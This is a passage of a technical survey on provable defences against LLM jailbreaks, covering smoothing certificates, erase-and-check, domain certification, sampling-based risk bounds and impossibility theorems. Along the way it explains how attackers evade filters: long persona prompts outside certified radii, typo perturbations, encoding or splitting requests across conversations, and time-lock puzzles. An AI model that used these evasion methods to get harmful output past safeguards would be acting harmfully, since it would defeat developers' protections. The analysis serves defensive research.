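| 0.1 | 3.87 | 3.72 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 6.57 | 6.41 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 12.35 | 11.47 | 14 |

The paper's abstract attributes the 6.41 to GPT-4o, but the detailed results show that the filter was Llama-3-8B. The paper also gives a threshold ten times as high for $\beta = 0.25$. That threshold would limit the masking radius to five, so the reported averages must come from the lower one.

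At $\beta = 1$ the system masks everything after the protected part, which makes it equivalent to erase-and-check, with an unlimited radius. Chen and colleagues prefer $\beta = 0.25$ because masking the whole suffix also removes words that make a request harmless.

Smoothing can help in practice against attacks too large for its certificate to cover. When attackers did not know about the defence, random token replacement raised Vicuna-7B's robustness to AutoDAN from 4% to 94%, although it did not help against in-context attacks. This success does not follow from the proof. Random changes evidently disrupt AutoDAN's prompts, as they do GCG's, but a prompt written to withstand them might succeed more often.

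### Smoothing with paraphrases and synonyms

Random masks and typos make text harder to read, so several later defences are designed to change the wording but keep the meaning. Their names often include the word "semantic", but none of the three below has a guarantee that covers every prompt with the same meaning.

Ji, Hou and colleagues proposed SemanticSmooth in 2024. It rewrites the prompt in several ways, for example by paraphrasing, summarising or translating it, and takes a vote over the replies. They tested it against GCG and two fluent attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, but did not prove a certified radius. A proof would require knowing how much the paraphrases of two different prompts overlap. This overlap is simple to calculate for random masks, but nobody can compute it for a language model's paraphrases of every prompt an attacker might write.

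Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) claim a certificate in *CluCERT*. A language model first ranks the words of the input by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. The system then makes copies, replacing a random selection of the remaining words with synonyms or similar words. It groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and decides the label by a vote among the copies in that group.

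The threat model lets an attacker replace up to $d$ words with anything, so "semantic" describes how the system makes its copies, not what the guarantee covers. A semantic guarantee would cover only attacks that replace words with synonyms. The 2020 method SAFER, as Chen and colleagues describe it, has this kind of guarantee, since both the defence and the permitted attacks replace words only with their synonyms.

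For a text of $n$ words of which each copy keeps $s$, CluCERT's bound says that an attack on $d$ words changes the probability of any label by at most

$$\gamma\left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}\right).$$

The part in brackets is the probability that a copy keeps at least one changed word and corresponds to $1-\beta^d$ in Chen and colleagues' bound. The new factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is supposed to measure how reliably the replacement step preserves the meaning.

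The certified radius depends heavily on $\gamma$. Suppose each copy of a 20-word text keeps six words, and a two-label classifier is right on every copy. The certified radius is one word with $\gamma = 1$ but 14 words with $\gamma = 0.5$, which would guarantee the same label after an attacker had rewritten 70% of the text. The knapsack argument shows that $\gamma$ has to be 1 if the classifier can be any function. A lower value therefore requires an assumption about the classifier or the replacement step, and that assumption would have to hold for every attack within the radius.

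Using synonyms also undermines the bound, which relies on the copies of the original and attacked texts being identical whenever the system hides all the changed words. A synonym depends on the word it replaces, so if an attacker has swapped "bomb" for "cake", the system will choose a substitute for "cake" and the copies will no longer match. The radius also applies to the shortened text, and changing one word of the full prompt could affect which words the language model keeps.

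Wang and colleagues tested CluCERT on jailbreak defence and other language tasks, and report that it gives larger certified radii with less computation than earlier methods. The comparison is meaningful only if the assumptions behind the larger radii hold, so it is weak evidence that the method covers longer attacks.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* claims the largest radii of the three for its method, Certified Semantic Smoothing. The method hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the request is harmful. The developers also fine-tune the model on prompts with missing tokens so that it learns to recognise a request from fragments. Again, the theorem measures changes by the number of tokens replaced, regardless of their meaning.

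With 70% of the tokens visible, the method reduced attack success rates on Llama-3-8B from 84.2% to 1.2% for GCG, from 72.1% to 1.5% for AutoDAN, and from 68.9% to 0.8% for TAP, in which one language model writes prompts to attack another. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. The paper reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens in the GCG test, more than twice Chen and colleagues' figure for suffixes.

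That radius can't be right. If each copy shows 70% of the tokens, a single replaced token appears in 70% of the copies. A classifier that gave the wrong answer whenever it saw that token would lose the vote, so a majority vote can't guarantee robustness to even one replacement. The paper describes such a classifier when arguing that its bound can't be improved.

The error is in the statement of the theorem. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a copy hides every changed token. The proof correctly shows that the winning label needs a lead of more than $2 - 2\rho$ over the other label, but the theorem and the algorithm use $1 - 2\rho$. Since no lead can exceed 1, the correct condition requires $\rho$ to be above one half. The table compares the reported radii with the largest ones this condition allows. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

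| Share of tokens visible | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

The method has no certificate at the settings where the model remains useful. The drop in attack success doesn't depend on the theorem, so training a model to recognise harmful requests from fragments may still be a good defence. But the evidence for it comes from tests against three automated attacks, and it warrants the same scepticism as any other defence that has been tested but not proven.

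## Can a length-bounded certificate cover a long human-written prompt?

The largest average radius that Chen and colleagues report for random masking is about 12 tokens, while a typical persona prompt adds several hundred. Four obstacles make this gap hard to close. Masking enough to cover hundreds of added tokens would also hide the request. Searching a long prompt piece by piece takes many filter calls, and each call can raise a false alarm. Some prompts never state the request in recognisable words. In other texts of the same length, the context makes the request harmless.

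Suppose a 600-token jailbreak contains a 20-token request, word for word, in the middle of 580 tokens of character description and rules. The calculations below for this prompt are illustrative, not experimental results.

### Masking hides the request too

Masking certificates compare texts of equal length. To apply one here, the defender can treat the plain request plus 580 tokens of neutral filler as the original, and the jailbreak as a version in which the attacker has replaced the filler. The certificate would then need a radius of up to 580 tokens.

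Even a radius of 500 is out of reach. If the system masks each token with probability $\beta$, the score it can guarantee after $d$ replacements is at most $\beta^d$, and this must not fall below the alarm threshold. With Chen and colleagues' threshold of $4.6\times10^{-5}$,

$$\beta^{500} \ge 4.6\times10^{-5} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta \ge \left(4.6\times10^{-5}\right)^{1/500} \approx 0.980 .$$

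The system would have to mask 98% of the tokens, which leaves on average 0.4 of the request's 20 tokens visible. The table gives the lowest masking rate for several radii.

| Radius | Tokens masked | Request tokens visible, on average | Copies showing none of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.8% | 12.6 | 2 in a billion |
| 100 | 90.5% | 1.9 | 14% |
| 500 | 98.0% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 580 | 98.3% | 0.3 | 71% |

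At these masking rates, the proof works only if the filter flags every masked copy of the original. For a radius of 500, the filter would have to flag the 67% of copies that contain only masks and bits of filler. A filter that did this would also flag almost any harmless prompt.

Changing the masking rate or the threshold does not let the certificate cover a long human-written prompt, because the keyword limit from the AdvBench tests applies here too. For a 20-token request, the radius cannot exceed 19, and it will be lower if the harm depends on only a few of the words.

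Chen and colleagues get larger radii for suffixes by leaving the start of the text unmasked, so that masks never hide the request. A defender can't do this when the request could be anywhere in the prompt. Chen and colleagues also consider an attacker who can both add a suffix and replace tokens elsewhere, which is closer to what a persona prompt does. The defender can append some tokens to the request and certify replacements throughout the combined text, but the radius is the same as for replacements alone, about two tokens on AdvBench.

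Chen and colleagues prove that, for a given smoothed score, the bound depends only on how many tokens the attacker changes, not on the prompt's length. With two changed tokens, a 600-token document gets the same bound as a 20-token request. The certificate doesn't cover the jailbreak because the jailbreak changes 580 tokens.

Random deletion handles added text more directly, since it needs no filler, but it runs into a similar limit. Its guarantee relies on copies that lose all 580 added tokens and still contain enough of the request for the filter to recognise. If the filter needs to see two particular words, and the system deletes each token with probability $\psi$, the guaranteed score is at most

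$$(1-\psi)^2\,\psi^{580} .$$

The best choice of $\psi$ makes this about $1.6\times10^{-6}$, roughly 29 times too low for the same threshold.

### Checking every window

Erase-and-check avoids the problem of sparse copies because the filter has to recognise only one of the remainders left after erasing. In the example, the added text forms two blocks, one before the request and one after it. Kumar and colleagues' version for several insertions allows the blocks to be anywhere, so it could have to check up to $(600\times580)^2$ combinations, or about 120 billion.

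If the request is in one piece, the defender can instead run the filter on every unbroken run of tokens, or window. A 600-token prompt has

$$\frac{600 \times 601}{2} = 180{,}300$$

windows. One of them is the request itself, so the usual proof applies however much text surrounds it.

Running that many checks is feasible. The running times that Kumar and colleagues report for their small DistilBERT filter imply roughly 3 milliseconds per check, or about nine minutes for the whole prompt on one graphics processor. Longer windows would take more time than the short texts they tested, but processing many at once would save time.

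False alarms are a more serious problem. If the filter wrongly flags one harmless window in 10,000, a harmless 600-token text would produce 18 false alarms on average, and a single one is enough for a refusal. The windows overlap heavily, so their errors are not independent and may cluster, with hundreds in some texts and none in others. The share of harmless texts refused is therefore hard to predict. If the errors were independent, the filter would need an error rate of about one in nine million to pass 98% of harmless texts of this length.

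The defender could reduce the number of checks by limiting window length. The harmful requests in Kumar and colleagues' tests have between 8 and 33 tokens, and a 600-token prompt contains 15,093 windows in that range. At the same error rate, a harmless text would then produce 1.5 false alarms on average. But the certificate would no longer cover requests longer than 33 tokens, which an attacker could easily write.

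Kumar and colleagues tested their two-block version on only 30 harmless prompts, erasing up to six tokens per block. It wrongly flagged more prompts than the one-block version, and its running time grew much faster. They say the more general versions of erase-and-check become infeasible for long attacks.

### Prompts that do not contain the request

Window checking works only if the prompt contains the request intact. The filter in the earlier example is meant to catch requests for bread recipes. A writer could ask the model to continue a letter in which an apprentice baker tells his sister about his first morning at work in full detail. The model might well produce a recipe, but "Explain how to bake bread" appears nowhere in the prompt, so no deletion can recover it.

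The filter might still flag some passage of the letter, and the certificate would then cover additions to that passage. But Kumar and colleagues got their 92% certified share from plain AdvBench requests, so it does not measure how many rewordings the filter would flag. Researchers would have to test that, and an attacker can look for a wording they did not test. Kumar and colleagues leave to future work threat models that allow changes to the request itself.

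A writer can also split the request and scatter its words through a story. If the words stay in order, deleting everything else recovers the request in principle, but there are about $10^{37}$ ways to choose which 20 of 600 tokens to keep. Deletion alone cannot restore the request if the writer changes the order.

A larger radius does not help when the original wording is missing. Under edit distance, an attacker can turn any 20-token request into any 600-token text with at most 600 edits, by replacing the 20 tokens and inserting 580 more. A filter with a certified radius of 600 for even one harmful request would therefore have to flag every text of up to 600 tokens, including harmless ones.

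### Context that makes a request harmless

A certificate can also force false alarms at much smaller radii. Chen and colleagues' keyword limit applies to any defence, not just masking. If changing $K$ words makes a request harmless, a filter with a radius of $K$ or more must flag the harmless version. Better proofs cannot raise this limit, because it comes from the meaning of the request.

The same reasoning applies to added words. In Chen and colleagues' example, four tokens telling the model not to answer are enough, so the limit for that request is three. Their average suffix radius of 6.41 is higher, which suggests a filter with this certificate would have to flag some messages of this kind.

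Adding 580 tokens leaves far more room to change what a request means. A news report might quote a threatening message and then describe the sender's arrest. A novelist might have a character demand a formula that nobody gives him, and a researcher might list harmful test requests to discuss them. All these texts can contain the same 20-token request as the jailbreak, with just as much text around it.

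A certificate that covers every addition of up to 580 tokens guarantees the same verdict for the news report as for the persona prompt.

How much this matters depends on the subject. A developer might decide to refuse any text that contains a detailed request for a chemical weapon, whatever the context, even though this would block some legitimate fiction and research. The guarantee would then be possible for requests that appear intact. The same policy would be much harder to defend for threats, fraud or burglary, which novelists and journalists often write about.

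### Smoothing and in-context attacks

Chen and colleagues say that their guarantees are less effective against expertise-based attacks, citing their own tests of an in-context attack. The table shows robustness, the share of requests on which the attack failed. The first two defences randomly change a quarter of the tokens, then use a diffusion language model to repair the text. The other three add protective text to the prompt: ICD adds examples of refusals, self-reminder adds a reminder to behave responsibly, and PAT adds wording found by optimisation.

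| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 100% | 86% |
| Random tokens | 16% | 100% | 73% |
| Masked tokens | 30% | 100% | 69% |
| ICD | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Self-reminder | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| PAT | 82% | 100% | 96% |

Smoothing made the attack much more successful on Vicuna. Chen and colleagues suggest that the repair model's rephrasing makes the harmful request harder to notice. They propose telling the repair model to remove harmful requests, but did not test this.

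The model's increased compliance is a different problem from a certificate that is too short. The lack of a guarantee outside the certified radius would not make the model more likely to comply, and neither would a filter that only blocks prompts. The language model must therefore have received the repaired text, and the repair must have helped the attacker. A short, fluent prompt could cause the same problem.

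A defender may be able to avoid it by passing the repaired copies only to the safety filter and giving the model the original prompt. This would not affect the certificate, which covers only the filter's label.

The evidence also comes from only 50 requests, so each one counts for two percentage points. On Vicuna, random tokens cut the number of failed attacks from 33 to 8, a drop far too large to be chance. The drops of 13 and 17 points on Llama-3 are less certain. The figures of 73% and 69% cannot come from a single run of 50 requests, because neither is a multiple of two. The results show that smoothing can backfire against one kind of readable attack, but they don't test whether certificates cover long prompts.

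### Repeating the request

Chen and colleagues also studied how the certified radius changes as harmful requests get longer. They lengthened the AdvBench requests, which are all short, by repeating each one up to five times, and computed new certificates for Llama-3-8B. The table shows the average radii for masking and the ceiling set by the keyword count.

| Copies of the request | Radius, 10% masked | Radius, 25% masked | Keyword ceiling | Best masking radius as a share of the ceiling |
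|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 2.12 | 86% |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 5.24 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.94 | 5.90 | 8.36 | 71% |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.84 | 14.6 | 47% |

The ceiling rises steadily because an attacker has to change the keywords in every copy to make the text harmless. One copy has 3.12 keywords on average, so $r$ copies have a ceiling of $3.12r-1$. The certified radii rise too, but they level off near the masking formula's maximums of four tokens at 10% and seven at 25%. The main limit shifts from the wording of the request with one copy to the proof by five copies.

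Chen and colleagues calculate that even an ideal filter, which fails only when the perturbation hides every keyword, would reach an average radius of 7.96 on the fivefold requests. They conclude that longer prompts may need new certification methods. The 7.96 figure probably reflects the perturbation rates they tested. With half the tokens masked and the same threshold, the masking formula would allow a radius of 13 for a text with 16 keywords, but the filter would then have to recognise the harm from almost any keyword left visible.

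The possible radius grows with the number of words an attacker must change to remove the harm, not with the prompt's total length. This also makes repetition an unusually favourable way to lengthen a prompt. Five copies of a 16-token request have about 80 tokens and state the harm in full five times, whereas the 600-token jailbreak in the example states it once.

A defender could use this by taking a known jailbreak as the original text. Many persona prompts describe an unscrupulous character at length, so an attacker might have to change many words before the prompt looked harmless. A certificate could then guarantee that the filter still catches the prompt after a few small edits. However, a radius of seven would not cover even modest rewriting. In Shen and colleagues' tests, typos in 5% of the words made an old jailbreak work again on GPT-3.5, and 5% of a 600-token prompt is about 30 tokens.

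### Why a short certificate can still be useful

A defence can be worthwhile without stopping every attack. Kumar and colleagues point out that programs like GCG can generate an endless supply of adversarial strings. With a limit of 20 tokens, erase-and-check stops every suffix up to that length on any request the filter recognises as harmful, including suffixes that future search methods might find. An attacker then has to use a longer addition or change the request. The defence therefore blocks a class of low-effort automated attacks, but not the long persona prompts that people already share.

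The case for smoothing certificates is weaker. Chen and colleagues call their radius of 6.41 practically significant, but also note that suffix attacks usually use 20 tokens. Smoothing may still help beyond its certified radius, though without a proof. The masking method in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* did so against GCG.

Chen and colleagues suggest combining smoothing with existing heuristic defences, which work well in practice but have no proof of robustness. Their results give this some support, since ICD and PAT both made Vicuna and Llama-3 more resistant to the in-context attack, while smoothing did not. But when they attacked the same models with an improved version of GCG that accounted for the defence, the three defences that add protective text left robustness at only 0–2%. The two smoothing defences held up much better, although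 that test may overstate their robustness.

A combination can preserve the certificate. Suppose the system refuses when either of two filters raises the alarm, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be their verdicts, with 1 for harmful. The combined verdict is

$$\max(h_1, h_2) \ge h_1 ,$$

so any guarantee for the first filter also holds for the pair. The second filter can be an ordinary classifier that reads the whole prompt and looks for signs of a jailbreak. The system will also refuse any harmless prompt that either filter flags, so the cost is more false alarms. Chen and colleagues did not test such a combination, but they acknowledge that adjusting the model's instructions and adding a simple detector may be the most effective protection in practice.

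### Restating the claim

Human-written jailbreaks are typically long and natural, at least those people shared in 2023, though the evidence for naturalness is less direct. Naturalness matters because the repair step may leave a fluent jailbreak working or even make it more effective.

Smoothing certificates guarantee robustness only against short additions, but the proof for erase-and-check works at any length if the request is intact and the filter recognises it. Covering longer additions takes more filter calls and requires the system to refuse a wider range of harmless texts. A certificate covers only prompts within a stated number of token changes from a recognised request, and a limit high enough to include long jailbreaks also includes legitimate texts that quote the request.

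The smoothing guarantee either applies to a particular prompt or does not, so calling it "less effective" against long prompts is also too mild. A prompt that adds 580 tokens to a request is far outside the published radii and has no guarantee, although the filter may still catch it. A handwritten jailbreak that adds only a few words can still be covered.

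## Guarantees that do not depend on prompt length

Some guarantees do not depend on the size of the attack, so they apply to prompts of any length. Domain certification limits how likely a system is to give a particular answer, whatever the user writes. Statistical certificates estimate how often a model answers harmfully, either to one fixed prompt or on average over many prompts. Neither fully protects a general assistant against a determined jailbreak writer.

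### Certifying the answer

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider a company that wants its chatbot to stay on one subject. In their example, a health service's chatbot should never help with tax fraud. Let $L(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a language model gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The model has an atomic certificate for $y$ if

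$$L(y \mid x) \le \varepsilon_y \quad \text{for every prompt } x .$$

A domain certificate applies the same limit $\varepsilon$ to the probability of each answer in a forbidden set $F$, for every prompt. This includes a 934-token persona prompt and a 70,000-token many-shot attack. The forbidden set contains off-topic answers that pose some risk, but not harmless gibberish.

An ordinary model has no useful certificate of this kind, since some prompt might make almost any answer likely. Emde and colleagues therefore add a second, much smaller model, the guide, and train it only on text from the permitted domain. The guide gives each answer a probability $G(y)$ without seeing the prompt, so a jailbreak has no direct influence on it. Their algorithm, VALID, works as follows:

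1. The main model writes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens.
2. The system sends $y$ to the user if $\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$.
3. Otherwise it discards $y$ and the main model tries again, up to $T$ times in all.
4. If every attempt fails, the system declines to answer.

The constant $k$ sets how much more likely the main model may find each token, on average, than the guide does.

The proof is short. In a single attempt, if $y$ fails the test in step 2, the user cannot receive it. If it passes, then $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. Either way, the probability that the user receives $y$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, and $T$ attempts multiply this by at most $T$. The complete system $M$ therefore satisfies

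$$M(y \mid x) \;\le\; T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x .$$

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side. An attacker can get a forbidden answer past the test only if the prompt makes the main model unlikely to write that answer.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with a main model that gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it is not. With $k = 2$, the main model's probability may be up to four times the guide's per token, so the on-topic answer passes and the off-topic one fails. For a single attempt, the bound on an off-topic answer of ten tokens is $(4 \times 0.01)^{10}$, or about $10^{-14}$, and at twenty tokens it is about $10^{-28}$.

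### One wording at a time

Emde and colleagues built systems for Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The guides have 34 to 184 million parameters, and the main models have about 2 or 8 billion. The researchers set $k$ so that each system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic samples. In all three domains, 95% of the off-topic test answers then had a certificate below $10^{-10}$.

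For the medical system, the off-topic answers came from a general question-answering dataset with the medical material removed. Certifying all of them at $10^{-5}$ caused the system to wrongly reject 15% of on-topic answers. The score on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions, fell from 73.4% to 66.7% at that level and to 47.7% at $10^{-10}$.

These probabilities are very small, but each applies to one exact wording. A service that handles ten requests a second receives about 315 million a year, so with a limit of $10^{-9}$ a given forbidden answer would appear at most about once every three years on average. A person trying to get help with fraud doesn't care which wording they receive. To cover all wordings, the defender would have to add up the bounds. For forbidden answers of $N$ tokens, the sum is

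$$T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(F_N),$$

where $G(F_N)$ is the total probability that the guide gives to all of them. With $k = 2$ and $N = 100$, the factor $2^{kN}$ is about $10^{60}$. The guide would have to give all forbidden 100-token answers together a probability below $10^{-60}$ for the bound to mean anything.

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable, and instead report the largest bound over a finite set of test answers. Their domain certificate therefore doesn't limit the chance that the system gives some off-topic answer. The empirical evidence on that is good. At the threshold that best separated off-topic from on-topic samples in the medical evaluation, the system rejected 99% of the off-topic samples and 1% of the on-topic ones.

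### Narrow services and general assistants

VALID suits a service whose permitted subject is far from anything harmful. If someone uses a persona prompt to ask the health chatbot about tax fraud, the guide evaluates the answer without the persona in its input, and it was never trained on text about tax fraud. Wolf and colleagues' theorem about long prompts does not conflict with this, because it describes what the main model writes, and VALID discards answers after the model has written them.

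A general assistant has to discuss chemistry, crime fiction and computer security. A guide trained on all of that would probably assign fairly high probability to many harmful answers. A small guide would also predict such varied text much worse than the main model, so the defender would need a larger $k$, and adding one to $k$ doubles the bound once for every token in the answer.

Even in a narrow domain, the guide measures only how plausible an answer sounds for the subject. Emde and colleagues expect that it often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and that VALID therefore can't align a model. A medical guide might find a lethal dose about as likely as a safe one. The probability a guide gives an answer also doesn't depend on the question. "Once a year" gets the same probability whether the question is how often to file a tax report or how often to shower, though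 it is a sensible answer only to the first.

An attacker might also tell the main model to begin its answer with a string to which the guide assigns a high probability. Emde and colleagues consider this difficult, because the attacker cannot see those probabilities and the guide would still assign a low probability to the harmful part.

### Sampling the answers to one prompt

For a general assistant, a developer can fix one prompt, sample many answers and count the harmful ones. If 1,000 independent answers contain none, the same calculation as for FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks gives 95% confidence that the true probability $p$ of a harmful answer to that prompt is at most about 0.3%, regardless of the prompt's length.

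*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934 that also works when some of the sampled answers are harmful. The interval splits the 5% chance of error between an upper and a lower limit, so the same 1,000 clean answers give an upper bound of 0.37% on the rate of harmful answers.

An attacker can resend a prompt, and if $p$ were 0.3%, about 230 attempts would give an even chance of a harmful answer. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million samples, none of them harmful. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, use survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, to estimate how many answers a model gives before the first unsafe one. They note that in well-aligned models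 this number may exceed any feasible number of samples.

Nazeri and colleagues add a way to find harmful answers that sampling would miss. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the model assigns each branch a probability. Once part of an answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful. The method explores a small part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. That total can't exceed the probability of a harmful answer, because the unexplored branches can only add to it.

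The model's activations, which tend to differ between harmful and harmless answers, guide the search. If the guidance is poor, the search finds less, but the lower bound remains correct.

In one test, the researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. At one setting, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer and gave an upper bound of 4.9% on the probability of one, while the tree search gave a lower bound of about one in 1.7 million. The true probability could be anywhere between these bounds. The test counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, whether or not the answer was useful.

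A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on the chance of an unsafe answer. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, point out that Nazeri and colleagues' tree search can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. *BEAVER*'s method explores the most probable branches first and tracks how much probability remains unexplored. If answers that pass a safety check account for 60% of the probability, those that fail account for 10%, and 30% is unexplored, then the chance of a safe answer is between 60% and 90%. These limits hold with certainty, not just with 95% confidence.

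The method was tested on five open models for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text. It certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling method with the same budget.

Every result of this kind depends on the judge that decides which answers are harmful. *C-SafeGen* (2026) makes this explicit by defining risk as one minus the probability that a guardrail model gives to the label "safe". A harmful answer that the guardrail model mistakes for a safe one therefore adds little to the measured risk, and the bound does not reflect the harm. This could matter for long prompts, because some filters in *LongGuard* deteriorated sharply as the text around a harmful passage grew.

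All of these bounds also apply to one prompt at a time. If an attacker changes a word, the developer has to start again.

### Averages over prompts and conversations

A developer can cover many prompts at once by drawing them at random from a stated distribution and bounding the average risk. Wadhwa and colleagues did this for requests wrapped in adversarial system prompts. For every task and model they tested, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of these contexts were risky.

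In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), who are not the CluCERT team, certify whole conversations. Their main tests use 68 harmful goals from HarmBench related to chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime. For each goal, they had language models write questions that approach it indirectly and kept 100. A random process then picks a sequence of questions to send. The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each combination of goal and random process, had GPT-4o judge the replies, and calculated Clopper–Pearson intervals.

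One process picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak before each with 20% probability. Another imitates an adaptive attacker, moving closer to the goal after an answer and backing off after a refusal. The table gives the median 95% intervals for the chance that a cybercrime conversation produced a catastrophic answer.

| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak | Adaptive questions |
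|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

With 50 samples, the upper bound cannot be lower than 7.1%, so these certificates are much more useful for showing danger than for ruling it out. The results also depend heavily on how the researchers chose the conversations. Compared with the jailbreaks, adaptive questions made Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b look much more dangerous and DeepSeek-R1 look somewhat safer.

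Another approach is to certify each turn and combine the results. If every turn is safe with a probability of at least $p$, the simplest bound for $k$ turns is $p^k$. At 99% per turn, this bound falls to 61% after 50 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens the bound by using patterns in how conversations move between kinds of content.

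### The prompt an attacker would choose

A low average risk is compatible with a prompt that always works. Let $q(x)$ be the chance of a harmful answer to the prompt $x$, let $D(x)$ be the probability of drawing $x$ from the distribution, and suppose the average risk is at most $\varepsilon$. The contribution of any one prompt to the average, $D(x)\,q(x)$, can't exceed the whole average, so

$$q(x) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{D(x)} .$$

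This does not limit the risk on $x$ unless $D(x)$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. If the distribution is natural text with a perplexity of 20, a particular 600-token prompt has a probability of about $10^{-780}$. Even an average risk of one in a trillion would allow that prompt to succeed every time.

A skilled writer looks for prompts that are more effective than average. In Timm and colleagues' tests on Grok 4.5, an expert's attacks were far more likely to be universal jailbreaks than randomly assembled ones. A correct bound on the average of the random set would have given a developer little information about the expert's attacks. The developer could sample from the expert's prompts instead, but the resulting bound might not apply to another writer with a different style.

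Wang and colleagues accept this limitation. They state that some conversation can be found that produces a catastrophic answer from any language model, so a worst-case certificate would not help compare models. Their intervals are useful for that comparison, and a high lower bound is strong evidence that harmful conversations are easy to find. Low upper bounds are more relevant to accidental harm, provided the distribution resembles what ordinary users write.

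### Why filtering by meaning cannot be complete

Some theorems suggest that no filter can provide complete protection. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, begin with Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has some property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter therefore can't correctly sort every program a model might write into malicious and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not technically apply to real systems, which have limited memory and inputs, although virus detection shows that the problem is hard in practice too.

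Their second argument applies to answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that the user may have a code the filter lacks, and that an encoded harmful text counts as harmful if the recipient can decode it.

Suppose the filter permits the answer "The weather is lovely" and forbids some harmful text. A code exists that turns the harmful text into that sentence. A filter that checks only the sentence can't distinguish a remark about the weather from the encoded harmful text, so by this standard it must forbid the sentence. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted answer, so the filter has to forbid everything or permit everything.

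This standard is extremely demanding, because it forbids any answer that could have a hidden meaning. The theorem doesn't estimate how often such codes would work, and a developer who accepts some risk can still run a useful filter. The theorem also assumes that the filter checks only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues note that the strict result does not cover a filter that also considers the input, as Constitutional Classifiers++ does.

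They describe another weakness that remains even then. A user can ask for harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. In the extreme case, the user extracts a text one bit at a time, with one permitted answer standing for 0 and another for 1. A text of 1,000 characters would take about 8,000 questions, and the model would have to encode every bit correctly. Splitting a request into larger pieces is more practical, but the user has to know how they fit together.

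None of this contradicts the guarantees above. Erase-and-check guarantees detection only when text is added to a request that its filter already flags. VALID limits the probability of particular wordings, and it would probably reject an encrypted answer because the guide model was not trained on such text. An answer encoded as ordinary medical sentences could get through, but the certificate is already loose for those sentences. The sampling bounds still hold for whatever the judge classifies as harmful, but they may miss encoded answers.

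Under the argument's assumptions, no useful answer filter can guarantee that users will never recover forbidden information. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely more on measures like access controls and user monitoring. They allow for exceptions when the developer tightly restricts both what users can ask and what the model can answer. Such a model would work like a large lookup table and be much less useful, and checking every combination of inputs and answers could require unreasonable resources.

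### Prompts that a fast filter cannot read

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a result about filters that check the prompt. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a long, predictable time to solve. Their puzzle asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large primes. Someone who knows only $n$ has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in a row, and extra computers are not believed to help. The person who set the puzzle knows $p$ and $q$, and can first reduce the exponent modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$.

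With $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the solver needs ten squarings. The setter divides $2^{10} = 1024$ by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and immediately computes the answer, $2^4 = 16$.

A language model that writes harmless prompts uses random numbers to choose each token. In the proof, the attacker replaces those numbers with a puzzle and an encrypted harmful request. The target model recovers the numbers from the resulting prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter with much less computing time can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

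The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the harmless prompts are varied enough to hide the numbers, and that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's weights. It also concerns a model that the researchers designed to look for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model's behaviour may be contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography that first seemed artificial later led to real attacks.

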